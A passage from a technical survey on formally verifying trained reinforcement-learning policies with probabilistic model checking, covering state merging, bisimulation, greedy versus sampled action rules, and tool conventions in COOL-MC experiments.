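Averaging with equal weights gives a crash probability of 0.2 per step and 0.36 over two steps. The two-step figure is much closer to the true value than either bound, but slightly too low, so a limit of 0.365 would wrongly come out as satisfied. Equal weights overstate the robot's chance of surviving both rooms, giving 0.8² = 0.64 instead of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, even though they seem right for a robot that alternates between the rooms. An engineer with only the averaged model could not tell whether the error was 0.01 or 0.5.

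Averaging is exact in one useful case. Suppose the robot makes a single trip, from x to y and on to a goal, and the requirement has no deadline. It still crashes with probability 0.37. On average it visits x once and y 0.9 times, so x gets weight 1/1.9 and y gets 0.9/1.9. At each step from the merged block, the robot has probability 0.195 of crashing, 0.332 of reaching the goal and 0.474 of staying in the block. The probability that it crashes before reaching the goal is therefore 0.195/(0.195 + 0.332) = 0.37, as before the merge.

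The same method works for any chain that takes a finite number of steps on average to reach the goal or a failure state, provided that those states are not merged with any others. With these weights, the expected numbers of visits to the blocks satisfy the same equations in the merged chain as in the original, and they determine the probability of ending in each final state. But to know the expected visits under the policy being checked, one must already have solved the original chain or estimated the visits from runs of that policy.

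The bounds are much worse on this trip. Merging has created a loop that the real robot cannot follow. In the open-choice model, the robot can leave x and be in x again, repeating this until it crashes, so the upper bound rises to 1. The lower bound is 0.3, for a robot that is in y straight away. A deadline would limit how many times the robot could go round the loop, which is one reason why bounds on step-limited properties are often better.

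The interval model is looser still, with a lower bound of 0.125. It can combine x's low probability of crashing, 0.1, with y's high probability of reaching the goal, 0.7, although no real state has both. The open-choice model rules out such combinations because it keeps each state's distribution whole. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiments, the interval bounds had a width of 1, and so were uninformative, on about half the benchmarks, and the game version was often tighter. Averaged models produced near-perfect policies in almost half the experiments. They can evidently be good for planning, where someone can test the resulting policy afterwards, but not when the averaged model is itself meant to be the test.

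### Why the upper bound holds

Two theorems apply these ideas directly to neural networks. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider a network that picks one action in each state of a continuous space. The environment is deterministic except for faults, such as an action that executes twice with some fixed probability. They build an open-choice model as follows:

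- Each block is a set of states, and it counts as failing if any of its members is a failure state.
- Within a block, the states in which the network picks the same action form subsets, and each subset becomes one choice in the MDP.
- For each choice and each possible fault, the MDP moves to a block that contains every state the real system could reach from that subset.

Let s be a state in block B. The theorem is that, for every k, the real probability of failing within k steps from s is at most the MDP's maximum probability of failing within k steps from B.

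The proof is by induction on k. For k = 0, the real probability is 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise, and if s is a failure state, B counts as failing. Suppose the claim holds for k − 1 steps. The state s belongs to one of the subsets of B, so the MDP has a choice with the same action that the network takes in s and the same fault probabilities. Whatever fault occurs, the real system lands in a state in the block that the MDP moves to. By assumption, that block's maximum for the remaining k − 1 steps is at least the real probability from that state. Averaging over the faults preserves the inequality, so this choice gives at least the real probability for k steps, and the maximum over all choices is at least as large.

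Randomised policies need more than this, because action probabilities can differ between states in a block. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) therefore compute lower and upper bounds on each action's probability within a subset and use them to build an interval MDP. Their theorem has the same form, except that the maximum is taken over the choices of subset and over all probabilities within the intervals.

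The induction needs one extra step. When the real system is in s, the interval MDP can use the network's own action probabilities in s, because they lie inside the intervals and add up to 1. From there the argument is the same as before. (The printed proof sets every transition to the top of its interval instead. Those values can add up to more than 1, in which case they are not a probability distribution, but the theorem holds anyway.)

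Both theorems give only upper bounds, so they can never prove a violation. Bacci and Parker warn that the interval MDP's other natural value, which maximises over the choices and minimises over the intervals, is not necessarily a lower bound. For the block with a safe and a fatal state, maximising over the choices gives 1 because the fatal state is one of the choices, even if the agent only reaches the safe one. Minimising over the choices as well would not be enough, because a block with even one failure state counts as failing for all its members. A sound lower bound would require a second model in which a block counts as failing only if all its members fail. Schmidt and colleagues avoid the problem by never merging a target state with a non-target state, and they prove both upper and lower bounds.

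The theorems also take the environment model as given. If the real pendulum is heavier than the modelled one, the bound may not hold for the real one. Extracting the subsets and intervals from a neural network is the hard part in practice, and the tightness of the resulting bounds has to be measured by experiment.

### Bisimulation

Merging a chain's states into blocks loses nothing when the partition is a bisimulation, meaning that any two states in the same block have the same labels and the same probability of moving into each block. The intervals then shrink to single points, the open choices within a block are identical, and an average is the same whatever the weights, so the three treatments produce the same model.

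That model also has the same verdict as the original for every PCTL property. The proof for "reach the goal within k steps" is by induction on k. For k = 0, the probability depends only on the labels, which agree within each block. For larger k, it depends on the probabilities of moving into each block and on the probabilities for k − 1 steps, which also agree within each block. All states in a block therefore have the same probability, and the same recursion computes it in the merged chain. Letting k grow extends the result to "eventually", and the same argument works for "until" and "always". Since the probabilities agree, either every state in a block meets a threshold such as P≥0.9 or none does. The threshold can then serve as a label inside a larger formula, so the result also holds for nested properties.

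Only labels that appear in the property matter. If the property mentions only the battery, states that differ in other respects may be able to share a block. In the taxi example, Schmidt and colleagues found that having a passenger on board made no difference to the risk of running out of battery.

For an MDP, the definition requires the same probabilities under every action, and by the same argument, merging states preserves the highest and lowest probabilities over all policies. It may not preserve the probabilities for one particular trained network. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives an example with dirty dishes in a room, where two observations are equivalent if the dishes are in the same places and equally dirty, whatever the wallpaper looks like. But a neural network that observes the room also observes the wallpaper, and its actions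 can depend on it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the network picks up a plate slowly in a white room, breaking it with probability 0.01, and quickly in a green room, breaking it with probability 0.2. An engineer who merges the two rooms and uses the network's action in the white one will get 0.01 for both. The verdict on a robot in the green room can therefore be wrong even though the merger was a correct bisimulation of the environment.

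It is safer to fix the policy first and then look for a bisimulation of the induced chain. This can also allow more merging, because states only have to agree on the actions the policy takes. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes an infinite row of positions in which a policy that always moves right needs only one abstract state. That abstract state would be little use for a policy that sometimes turns back.

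### Merging by reward

Much of the research on merging states in reinforcement learning aims instead to find good policies faster. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise five kinds of state abstraction from their earlier unified theory. The strictest preserves the one-step model; their example is bisimulation. The other four merge states that share Q-values under every policy, Q-values under the optimal policy, the best action and its value, or only the best action. Under all but the last, the best policy in the merged model is also best in the original.

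None of the four looser kinds preserves a crash probability. Suppose there is only one action. In state x, it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode safely. In state y, it gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.5, and otherwise the agent crashes and receives nothing. Both states have a Q-value of 1 and the same best action, so all four kinds allow a modeller to merge them, although the agent never crashes from x and crashes half the time from y.

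These looser mergers are attractive because they can produce much smaller models. In Walsh and colleagues' test grid, a state has four variables. Merging by optimal Q-value keeps three of them, merging by best action and value keeps two, and merging by best action alone keeps one, which is too few for planning to find the best policy. Two variables are enough for someone who only wants a high reward, but even keeping three may lose information needed to work out how often the agent crashes.

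Even bisimulation can fail to preserve the verdict if it compares rewards instead of labels, as definitions in reinforcement learning often do. If the reward function doesn't penalise a certain kind of collision, a state where the agent has just collided can end up in the same block as a harmless one. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, handle this by defining bisimulation with respect to rewards, labels or both. Preserving a PCTL verdict requires comparing labels.

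### States that are almost alike

Exact bisimulation is sensitive to tiny differences in transition probabilities. If one state moves to the next block with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8999, they can't share a block. Such differences are common in continuous environments, so it is more realistic to merge states that behave almost alike and bound the error.

For properties with a step limit, the bound 1 − (1 − e)^k from the comparison of greedy and softmax policies also applies to the merged chain, provided the labels agree within every block. Here e is the largest total variation distance between a state's distribution over next blocks and the one the merged chain uses. For the robot that shuttles between two rooms, the averaged crash probability of 0.2 per step is within 0.1 of each room's probability, so the error over two steps is at most 0.19. The true probability is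 therefore between 0.17 and 0.55, a slightly wider range than the interval model's 0.19 to 0.51.

A verdict on a single step-limited property is therefore safe if the threshold is further from the computed probability than the error bound. Two kinds of PCTL property fall outside this guarantee:

- If the property has no step limit, no e above zero is small enough in general, as the example by Spork and colleagues showed.
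- If the property contains another threshold inside it, a tiny error can flip the inner one. Take the requirement that within ten steps the agent reaches a state from which the next step is safe with probability at least 0.9. If the next step is safe with probability 0.9005 from every real state and 0.8995 in the merged chain, the agent meets the inner condition everywhere in reality and nowhere in the model, and the outer probability changes from 1 to 0.

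Delgrange and colleagues get around the missing step limit by discounting. If the agent reaches the target after t steps, the run counts as γ^t instead of 1, where γ is a discount factor below 1. This equals the probability of reaching the target if every run has a chance of 1 − γ of being cut off at each step, so the discount works like a random deadline. They train a network to map the states of an unknown environment to a finite set of abstract states, together with an MDP over those abstract states. Let L be the average total variation distance between the environment's true distribution over next abstract states and the one in the learned MDP. They prove that the discounted probabilities of reaching a target in the two models differ on average by at most

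γL / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and L = 0.001, the bound is 0.099. It grows without limit as γ approaches 1 and the discounted probability approaches the ordinary one, so it can't settle an undiscounted requirement.

The bound also applies only to an average over the states that the agent visits in the long run, whereas a PCTL verdict is about the initial state. To turn the average into a bound for one state, we have to divide it by the fraction of time the agent spends there. If episodes last 100 steps and always start in the same state, which the agent never revisits during an episode, that fraction is 1%. The bound of 0.099 then becomes 9.9, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Lowering the bound for the initial state to 0.01 would require an L of about one in a million.

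Another problem is that nobody can compute L in an unknown environment. Delgrange and colleagues instead estimate an upper bound on it from recorded steps, by averaging 1 minus the probability that the learned MDP gave to what happened next. About 22,000 steps are enough to estimate this average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. In a deterministic environment, a perfect model scores 0. But if every step has two equally likely next abstract states, even a perfect model scores 0.5, and with γ = 0.99 the resulting bound is 49.5. The guarantee is therefore strongest where there is least randomness, which is a drawback for a method meant for probabilistic model checking.

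Delgrange and colleagues also distil the original network into a simpler policy that chooses its action based on the abstract state. Their bounds compare this distilled policy in the environment with the same policy in the learned MDP. That is the right comparison if the operator deploys the distilled policy, but the verdict does not cover the original network if the operator keeps using that instead.

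### Two sound models cannot contradict each other

A sound abstraction gives lower and upper bounds on the true probability. (When a method has no lower bound, as with Bacci and Parker's, we can use 0.) The ranges from two sound abstractions of the same system must overlap, because both contain the true probability. But one range may be much wider, so one model may give a verdict where the other is inconclusive. For the robot's single trip from x to y and on to the goal, the open-choice model puts the crash probability between 0.3 and 1, and the interval model puts it between 0.125 and 1. If the limit is 0.2, the first range shows a violation and the second is inconclusive.

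Two sound analyses of the same system cannot prove opposite verdicts, one "satisfied" and the other "violated". Suppose the requirement allows a failure probability of at most 0.2. Proving it satisfied takes an upper bound of 0.2 or less, and proving it violated takes a lower bound above 0.2. The true probability cannot meet both bounds.

If two models contradict each other, either they describe different systems or at least one of them is unsound. Even with the same policy, the models may start from different states, end episodes at different points or label different states as failures. If one model's step lasts twice as long as the other's, "within ten steps" also means two different deadlines. An unsound model might be an averaged one, or a correct one solved with too little numerical precision. The contradiction isn't enough to identify which of these is the cause, but one model being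 coarser can't explain it, so it is a reason to look for a mistake instead of refining the models further.

Two models can agree and both be wrong, so agreement alone does not show that a verdict is right. An average always lies between the smallest and the largest value, so an averaged chain is one of the chains allowed by the interval model built from the same blocks. Its result therefore always falls within the interval bounds, and whenever the interval model decides a requirement, the averaged model gives the right verdict too. But comparing the two models can never reveal bad weights. In the block with a safe and a fatal state, the averaged failure probability of 0.01 lies between the bounds of 0 and 1, even for the agent that fails every time. Splitting the block in the interval model would reveal the error, because both bounds for that agent would then be 1.

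## Experiments that check one network under two action rules

Gross and Spieker ran the most direct test of greedy against softmax extraction on trained networks. They trained agents for three small games and used Storm to check each of them three times. The first check used only the network's most probable action in each state, and the second used its full action distribution. The third left the network out and checked the whole environment. They trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method, so the second check was of the policy that training optimised.

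In Freeway, a chicken tries to cross a busy road, and the episode ends when it gets across or a car hits it. In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall and moves left or right to dodge falling objects. In Avoidance, an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles until it collides with one.

| Property | Most probable action only | Full action distribution | No policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: gets across | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 |
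| Freeway: goes back to the start | 1.0 (21 states, 0.5 s) | 1.0 (272 states, 6 s) | 1.0 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 |

The action rule makes no visible difference in three rows, but in Crazy Climber the collision probability is 0 under the greedy rule and 1 under sampling. Any limit below 1 is therefore satisfied under the greedy rule and violated under sampling. The original COOL-MC handled stochastic policies by always taking the most probable action, so it would have reported that this climber never collides. Gross still describes the tool in 2026 as following one action per state, so anyone who wants the sampled chain should check which construction they are running.

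### Why the climber always falls foul of something

Gross and Spieker cite the Crazy Climber result as evidence that their method is precise, but they don't explain the result. It looks like the patrol example, in which a small risk recurs forever, and their numbers allow a partial test of this explanation.

The property has no step limit and the game, as described, has no end, so a rare mistake has unlimited time to happen. That isn't true of Freeway, where the episode ends when the agent reaches the far side of the road, or of Avoidance, where the property covers only the first 100 steps.

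The state counts show that the sampled chain is finite. If its collision probability is exactly 1.0, a collision must be reachable from every state the climber can get to, because otherwise the climber would have some chance of entering a state where nothing could ever hit it. Any other softmax policy can follow the same paths to a collision, since it never rules out an action, and in a finite chain it eventually will, given unlimited time. Every softmax network would therefore get 1.0 in this model, including an untrained one and a very careful one at a low temperature. The result depends on the wall and the falling objects, and it contains almost no information about this network.

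The training reward is the only evidence of how large the collision risk per step is. The climber earns one point per level and averaged 76.22 points over 100 episodes. If it can gain at most one level per step, its episodes lasted at least 76 steps on average, so a constant risk would have to be below about 1.3% per step. The results set no lower limit. At 1.3%, the climber would collide within 100 steps with probability 0.73. At 0.1% this probability falls to 0.10, and at one in a million to 0.0001. The query without a deadline returns 1.0 in all three cases.

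So a recurring risk is enough to explain the divergence, but it is still unclear whether that risk is small enough to ignore in practice. A query with a deadline would have settled this and added very little computing time. Storm handled the same 40,960 states in 0.4 seconds without the network, so nearly all of the 1,313 seconds went into building the chain with the network, and Gross and Spieker call the checking time negligible.

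The greedy result may be 0.0 because the greedy climber stays in one column where nothing ever hits it. The sampled chain has exactly five times as many states as the greedy one, which would fit a wall with five columns where the sampling climber sooner or later drifts into the other four. This is only a guess based on the state counts.

### How much the agreements are worth

The two Freeway results agree to one decimal place, but they could still be 0.66 and 0.74, and only the second would meet a requirement of at least 0.7. The Avoidance results agree to two decimal places, which is more impressive given that the sampled chain has 25 times as many states.

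The training rewards provide a rough check on the sampled chains. The Freeway agent earns one point for crossing, so its average reward of 0.78 over the last 100 episodes is also its success rate. With so few episodes, that rate is compatible with a true probability of 0.7. The Avoidance agent earns 100 points for every step without a collision, so its average reward of 6,194 corresponds to about 62 steps. If the risk were the same at every step, the agent would collide within 100 steps with probability 0.80, close to Storm's result of 0.84.

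But the agreement in Avoidance may be due more to the game than to the policy. The counts 625 and 15,625 are 5⁴ and 5⁶, which would fit a 5×5 grid with three moving objects, including the agent, and a greedy agent that never leaves its starting cell. If so, an agent that stands still does exactly as well as one that can reach every cell, which would be odd for a policy that had learned to dodge. The minimum collision probability over all policies is missing, and the no-policy column doesn't supply it because it appears to contain maxima. If that minimum were close to 0.84, nearly any sensible policy would give the same result, and the agreement would be weak evidence about the effect of action rules.

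One divergence in four comparisons is also too little evidence to estimate how often the action rule matters. Gross and Spieker trained one network per game from one random seed. They didn't vary the temperature or include a Q-learning agent.

Modellers might still prefer the greedy chain, which took 1.5 seconds instead of 1,325 in Avoidance and may be the only chain that fits in memory for a larger game. These savings are a reason to build it for an agent that acts greedily, but they don't make it a fair approximation of an agent that samples.

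Raviv and colleagues (2023) nearly supplied the missing Q-learning case in *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods*. They trained stochastic agents on 10×10 and 20×20 Frozen Lake grids and used PRISM to compute the probability of reaching the goal. They also periodically extracted the greedy policy from the Q-table and used a non-probabilistic model checker to test whether it reached the goal from every starting position. When it did not, they added the failing path to the training data. This raised the chance of success from almost zero to a useful level on both grids, but they don't report the two checks side by side for any one Q-table. Even if they had, a policy could have passed the non-probabilistic check and had a low probability of success in PRISM without contradiction, because only PRISM's model contained probabilities.

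### One quantum circuit under several kinds of noise

*Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* comes closer to a sweep over action distributions, although it varies hardware noise instead of temperature. Each policy is a small quantum circuit. Measuring the circuit produces an action at random, and training adjusts its gates to make good actions more likely. Gate errors on real quantum hardware change the action probabilities, so the same trained circuit follows a different policy on a noisy machine. Gross, who also wrote this study, calculates the exact probabilities for each type and level of noise and builds a separate Markov chain from them.

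Without noise, the quantum agents did slightly worse than ordinary networks trained for the same 10,000 epochs:

| Property | Quantum, no noise | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: gets across | 0.621 | 0.7 |
| Frozen Lake: reaches the goal | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Frozen Lake: falls into a particular hole from the top row | 0.124 | 0.061 |
| Ski: reaches the goal | 0.437 | 0.45 |

Both Frozen Lake agents are very poor, and Gross says that strong agents were not the aim. Within each row, the two chains have the same number of states and transitions, because both policies give every action some probability. (The Freeway chains have 2,080 transitions, whereas the PPO agent's had 2,000. Either the game model changed slightly or some of the PPO network's probabilities rounded to zero.)

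Adding noise raised some goal probabilities and lowered others. Bit-flip errors, which swap the circuit's zeros and ones, lowered them in every game. Depolarising noise, which pushes the circuit towards complete randomness much as a high temperature does to a softmax, was the most harmful. But phase-flip errors slightly improved the Ski agent. A low level of amplitude damping, in which the circuit's quantum bits lose energy, raised the Ski agent's goal probability to 27% above that of the ordinary network. If this is a relative gain, the probability rose from 0.437 to about 0.57, and the agent would go from violating a requirement of at least 0.5 to satisfying it. More damping removed the benefit.

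Ski is simple enough to work out what greedy extraction would do. The agent starts in state 1 and must reach state 6, choosing left or right on the way. The chain has seven states and twelve transitions, which fits a game where the correct choice moves the agent one state forward and the wrong one makes it crash. In such a game, the goal probability is the product of the probabilities of making each of the five choices correctly. A goal probability of 0.437 corresponds to about 0.85 per choice, and 0.57 to about 0.89.

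A greedy Ski agent would reach the goal with probability 1 if the right action is the more probable one in all five states, and with probability 0 if it is the less probable one in any state. With a product of 0.57, the right action must be the more probable one in all five, because one probability below 0.5 would bring the product below 0.5. With a product of 0.437, the greedy agent's probability of reaching the goal could be either 0 or 1, and we don't know which because the study contains no greedy chains.

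Each of these chains is correct only for a machine whose noise matches the modelled noise. Gross calls the chain exact when the policy was trained in a simulator with matching noise, but an idealised approximation for physical hardware, where nobody knows the noise precisely. This kind of chain can't represent noise that changes over time.

### Forty-eight networks scored by playing

Some studies that run the policy and record its score make much larger comparisons. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested 48 PPO networks on eight games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. Each network played unseen levels both by sampling its actions and by always taking the most probable one. The baseline was a player that chose actions at random. The table shows average scores for six of the games, with six networks per game and 384 episodes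 per network under each rule.

| Game | Sampled | Greedy | Random player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Coinrun | 5.72 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| Heist | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.15 |
| Starpilot | 18.35 | 17.89 | 1.67 |
| Bossfight | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.09 |
| Fruitbot | 22.89 | 25.79 | −2.66 |

In Miner, the same weights score five times as much as the random player under one action rule and half as much as the random player under the other. In Fruitbot, all six networks scored higher under the greedy rule. The differences in Starpilot and the two games left out of the table are within the noise.

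Heist scores translate directly into a reachability property, because an agent scores 10 points for completing a level and nothing otherwise. The sampling agents completed about 29% of levels, the greedy agents 5% and the random player 32%. The sampling agents would satisfy a requirement to complete a level with probability at least 0.2, and the greedy agents would violate it, which is the reverse of the result for Crazy Climber.

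Keshari considers two explanations for greedy scores below chance. One is that the greedy agent picks an action with only a narrow lead and then repeats a failing sequence, like the robot that crosses back and forth in front of its door. The other is that only 4 to 11 of ProcGen's 15 buttons do different things in any given game, so the probability of a single move can be split across several buttons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy gives probability 0.2 to each of three buttons that move the agent left, and 0.4 to waiting. The policy moves left 60% of the time, but the greedy version waits. A modeller who applies greedy extraction to the raw outputs would build the same mistake into the chain.

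To test the second explanation, Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent buttons before picking the most probable effect. This changed the agent's choice on 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, but the scores stayed below the random player's. In Coinrun, the agent performed worse with this change. These results favour the explanation based on narrow leads and repetition, although Keshari notes that the experiment doesn't isolate that explanation, partly because some buttons are equivalent only in certain states.

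These networks were trained only briefly and most played poorly, so their action probabilities were still widely spread, which is when the two rules differ most. The choice of rule hardly mattered in Starpilot, where the probabilities were most concentrated. Longer training may therefore close some of the gaps, but in Heist the greedy agents still did worse than random play on unseen levels after 25 million steps instead of 8 million.

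Conventions for deploying agents differ. Keshari examined the code of twelve earlier ProcGen projects and found that all eleven that test on unseen levels sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents. In nine of them, the evaluation code doesn't set the rule explicitly. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), however, describes training a softmax policy and deploying its greedy version as common in deep reinforcement learning and language-model training. For agents that see only part of the state, *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that sampling worked best in preliminary tests, as the corridor example suggests it would. A modeller has to read the code that picks the action because, as Keshari warns, a program can have a setting labelled "deterministic" and still sample at every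 step.

### Switching off the noise in continuous control

For continuous actions, where the deterministic version of a policy is its command without the added noise, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, bound the effect of switching the noise off. The expected reward, and the expected cost of each kind of constraint violation, change by at most

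L · σ · √d

where σ is the noise level, d is the number of action dimensions, and L measures how sharply the reward or cost responds to a change in the actions. With noise on the actions, L also depends on the length of the run. This resembles the bound on how far two policies can drift apart in k steps, and it has a similar weakness. It is useful for smooth costs such as fuel consumption, but a tiny change in steering can decide whether a car clips a post, and for a collision probability L may be enormous or may not exist.

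A good result with noise doesn't guarantee a good result without it. Suppose a car swerves one metre to the left or right of a post with equal probability, so it always misses. The average of the two commands is to drive straight ahead, so a deterministic version that executes this average hits the post every time.

Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, prove a bound that covers this kind of failure. They study a hybrid truck whose battery has to end each trip between 54.8% and 55.2% charged. They show that the deterministic policy's distance outside this band is at most the sampled policy's average distance plus a term that depends on the variance of the noise and the curvature of the system's response. If the final charge responds linearly to the actions, this term is zero, so the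 deterministic policy's distance is no greater than the sampled average. Otherwise the sampled policy can pass while the deterministic one fails. They describe this happening with an earlier version of their training method, in which the penalty for missing the band faded once the sampled trips were passing, and the deterministic policy then drifted outside the band.

Other recent work treats the two rules separately. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports safety costs both with and without exploration noise because they "can differ appreciably". *Evidence Acquisition and Stopping via Lattice Distillation* (2026) proves one guarantee for greedy choice and another for sampling. The sampling guarantee has an extra term for the temperature, since a sampling agent takes some inferior actions even if it has learned the intended probabilities perfectly.

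The action rule stops mattering for safety if the designer first removes the dangerous actions. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026), for example, lets the agent choose only among controller settings designed to keep the system safe. None of its 40 test runs ended unsafely, whether the agent chose greedily, mixed in random choices or chose entirely at random from the safe set. Performance suffered, though, and the number of switches between settings rose from about 206 per run with 10% random choices to 987 with only random choices. Forty safe runs are still compatible with a failure probability of around 7%, so establishing safety requires a proof that every permitted setting is safe.

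## Action masks, output parsers and state encodings inside the tools

The action in the model depends on both the action rule, such as greedy or softmax extraction, and the verification tool's code around the network. Before the network runs, the tool turns a state into a list of numbers or a text prompt. Afterwards, it breaks ties, reads an action out of a written answer, or replaces an action that the environment does not allow. Two tools that differ in any of these conventions can build chains for different policies from the same weights.

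### One query per state

COOL-MC is a good case study because its papers describe most of its conventions. It builds the chain with a depth-first search that queries the policy once in each reachable state and stops at states that can no longer affect the property. In the original *COOL-MC* paper, a 10×10 grid with two moving obstacles has about 1.08 million states and 118.6 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on an 8 GB laptop. The chain for one trained policy still has a million states but only 29.3 million transitions, and Storm could check it.

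Since the search only uses the policy's answers, the verdict applies to the network together with all the code around it. The search also reuses each answer whenever it revisits that state. This is harmless for an ordinary network, which always gives the same output for the same input, but not for a language model that samples its answers.

### When the chosen action is unavailable

A taxi can't drop off a passenger it isn't carrying, but the network controlling it may still give "drop" the largest output. Gross documents that COOL-MC then takes the first available action in alphabetical order. A common alternative is an action mask, which removes unavailable actions before the outputs are compared, so the agent takes the available action with the largest output.

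This choice can change the verdict even in a model with three states. A delivery robot starts at a junction and ends up either at its destination or in a crash. It reaches the destination with probability 0.95 if it takes the bypass and 0.7 if it takes the tunnel. It can charge its battery only at the depot, but at the junction its network outputs 5 for "charge", 4 for "tunnel" and 1 for "bypass". The robot must reach its destination with probability at least 0.8.

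| If "charge" is unavailable | The robot | Arrives with probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First available action, alphabetically | takes the bypass | 0.95 | satisfied |
| Action mask | takes the tunnel | 0.70 | violated |
| The command has no effect | stays at the junction forever | 0 | violated |

The first verdict even depends on what the roads are called. Renaming the bypass "western road" puts the tunnel first in alphabetical order and lowers the probability to 0.70, although the roads and the network are unchanged.

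Sampling doesn't remove the problem. At temperature 1, the softmax gives "charge" a probability of 0.72. The robot arrives with probability 0.88 if the tool transfers that probability to the bypass, and 0.71 if it rescales the other two probabilities instead.

In the bridge-maintenance study, *COOL-MC*, the first action in the alphabet is "do nothing on all three bridges". An action is unavailable when it costs more than the remaining budget. Replacing two bridges costs 8 units, so an agent that chose this with 7 units left would fall back to the first action and repair nothing that year, whereas a mask would give it the best repair it could afford. Gross labelled all 27,856 states of the chain with the agent's action, and none had the "do nothing" label. If the labels record the action that the tool executed, the fallback was never used, and the failure probability of 0.0355 would be the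 same with a mask.

### Ties

Greedy extraction also needs a tie-breaking rule, and Gross's definition of the policy doesn't include one. Exact ties are rare in a trained network with 32-bit numbers, but they become more likely if an engineer rounds the numbers to save memory. In the usual 16-bit format, 4.001 rounds to 4.000. Ties can also arise in a network built from explicit rules, where each rule raises the output of one action when its condition holds. In a state where no rule applies, several actions may have the same output.

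When actions tie, numerical libraries often return the first one, so the order of the outputs determines which action the agent takes. Suppose that "cross" and "go through the door" tie in both cells for the robot that moves between two cells in front of a door. The robot reaches the goal with probability 0 if "cross" comes first and with probability 1 if "go through the door" does. Breaking the tie at random also gives probability 1, though the robot takes longer on average.

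### Changing what the network sees

COOL-MC can also alter the network's input, which it calls feature remapping. Write a state as (q, i), where i is one feature, such as the fuel level, and q is everything else. For a function μ that replaces one value of the feature with another, the remapped policy is

τ(q, i) = π(q, μ(i))

Only the policy's input changes. In one of the taxi experiments, the network receives a fuel level of 6 whenever the true level is between 6 and 10, but the true level still falls as the taxi uses fuel. This differs from merging states because the model still keeps all the levels separate.

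The effect on the verdict varies widely. In the bridge study, Gross reduced the ten possible conditions of the first bridge to three, which changed the failure probability only from 0.03547 to 0.03542. Gross then remapped the year so that the network always saw one of the last four years of the 20-year plan. The failure probability rose to 0.0754, above the study's example limit of 0.05. Gross concludes that the agent had learned to save on maintenance near the end of the plan, when later failures no longer count.

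A remapped policy is a different policy, so its failure probability does not bound the original's. COOL-MC also offers feature abstraction, which does give bounds. It groups the values of a feature, such as fuel levels 8, 9 and 10, and in each state allows every action that the network would take for any value in the group. The resulting MDP has a minimum and a maximum failure probability. The original policy's probability lies between them, as it does with the MDP that keeps every softmax action. So does the probability of any remapped policy whose remapping keeps each value within its group.

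The most drastic change is to remove a feature by setting its weights in the network's first layer to zero. The study *COOL-MC* does this to a policy that orders blood platelets, which expire within five days. The policy runs out of stock within 200 steps with probability 0.029. Removing the number of freshest units from its input raises this by 1,048%, to about 0.33, and removing the number of next-freshest units raises it by 883%, to about 0.29. Both probabilities exceed the example limit of 0.05. Removing pending orders has no effect.

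Gross takes this as evidence that the policy relies on its information about fresh stock. That is plausible, but the result is odd because a zero input is the same as a report of no fresh stock, which should make a sensible policy order more and run out less often. The fallback may explain this. In this model, an order that would exceed the storage capacity is unavailable, and the alphabetical rule replaces it with an order of zero. Counting how often this happens in the altered chain would show whether the network itself orders too little or the tool is cancelling its orders.

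### The sepsis policy

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) studies an agent that chooses doses of fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for intensive-care patients with sepsis. The model has 717 states and comes from about 17,000 patient records. PRISM identifies each state only by a number, because a file that included all the measurements would take up several gigabytes. The network's input comes from a separate table, which lists 47 measurements for each clinical state. The table is therefore part of the policy, although it isn't in the PRISM file. If somebody swapped two of its columns by mistake, the check would still run, but on a different policy.

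Gross first trained the network to imitate an optimal policy computed by Storm, then continued training it with PPO under a shield, a program that replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The check leaves out the shield, and the network still reaches a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible in this model (the lowest is 0.633). Leaving out the shield was right for judging the network, because with it even an untrained network would have scored 0.8751, provided that every course of treatment eventually ends.

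The network relied most on the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Survival fell more when this measurement was removed than when any other single measurement was. In a separate test that shuffled the measurements, it had the most influence on the chosen action in 93.4% of states. Gross suspects that the network mainly continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This does no harm in the model, where the last dose and the patient's condition are correlated, but it could fail for patients whose earlier treatment was different.

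A network that reads measurements can also accept states from another model. Gross proposes training on a small MDP and then checking the policy on a larger one that is too big to solve exactly. This would be a valuable use of induced chains, but the experiment doesn't test it because training and verification use the same 717 states.

### A language model as the policy

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, used language models to choose the actions directly. Their policy has three parts:

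π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

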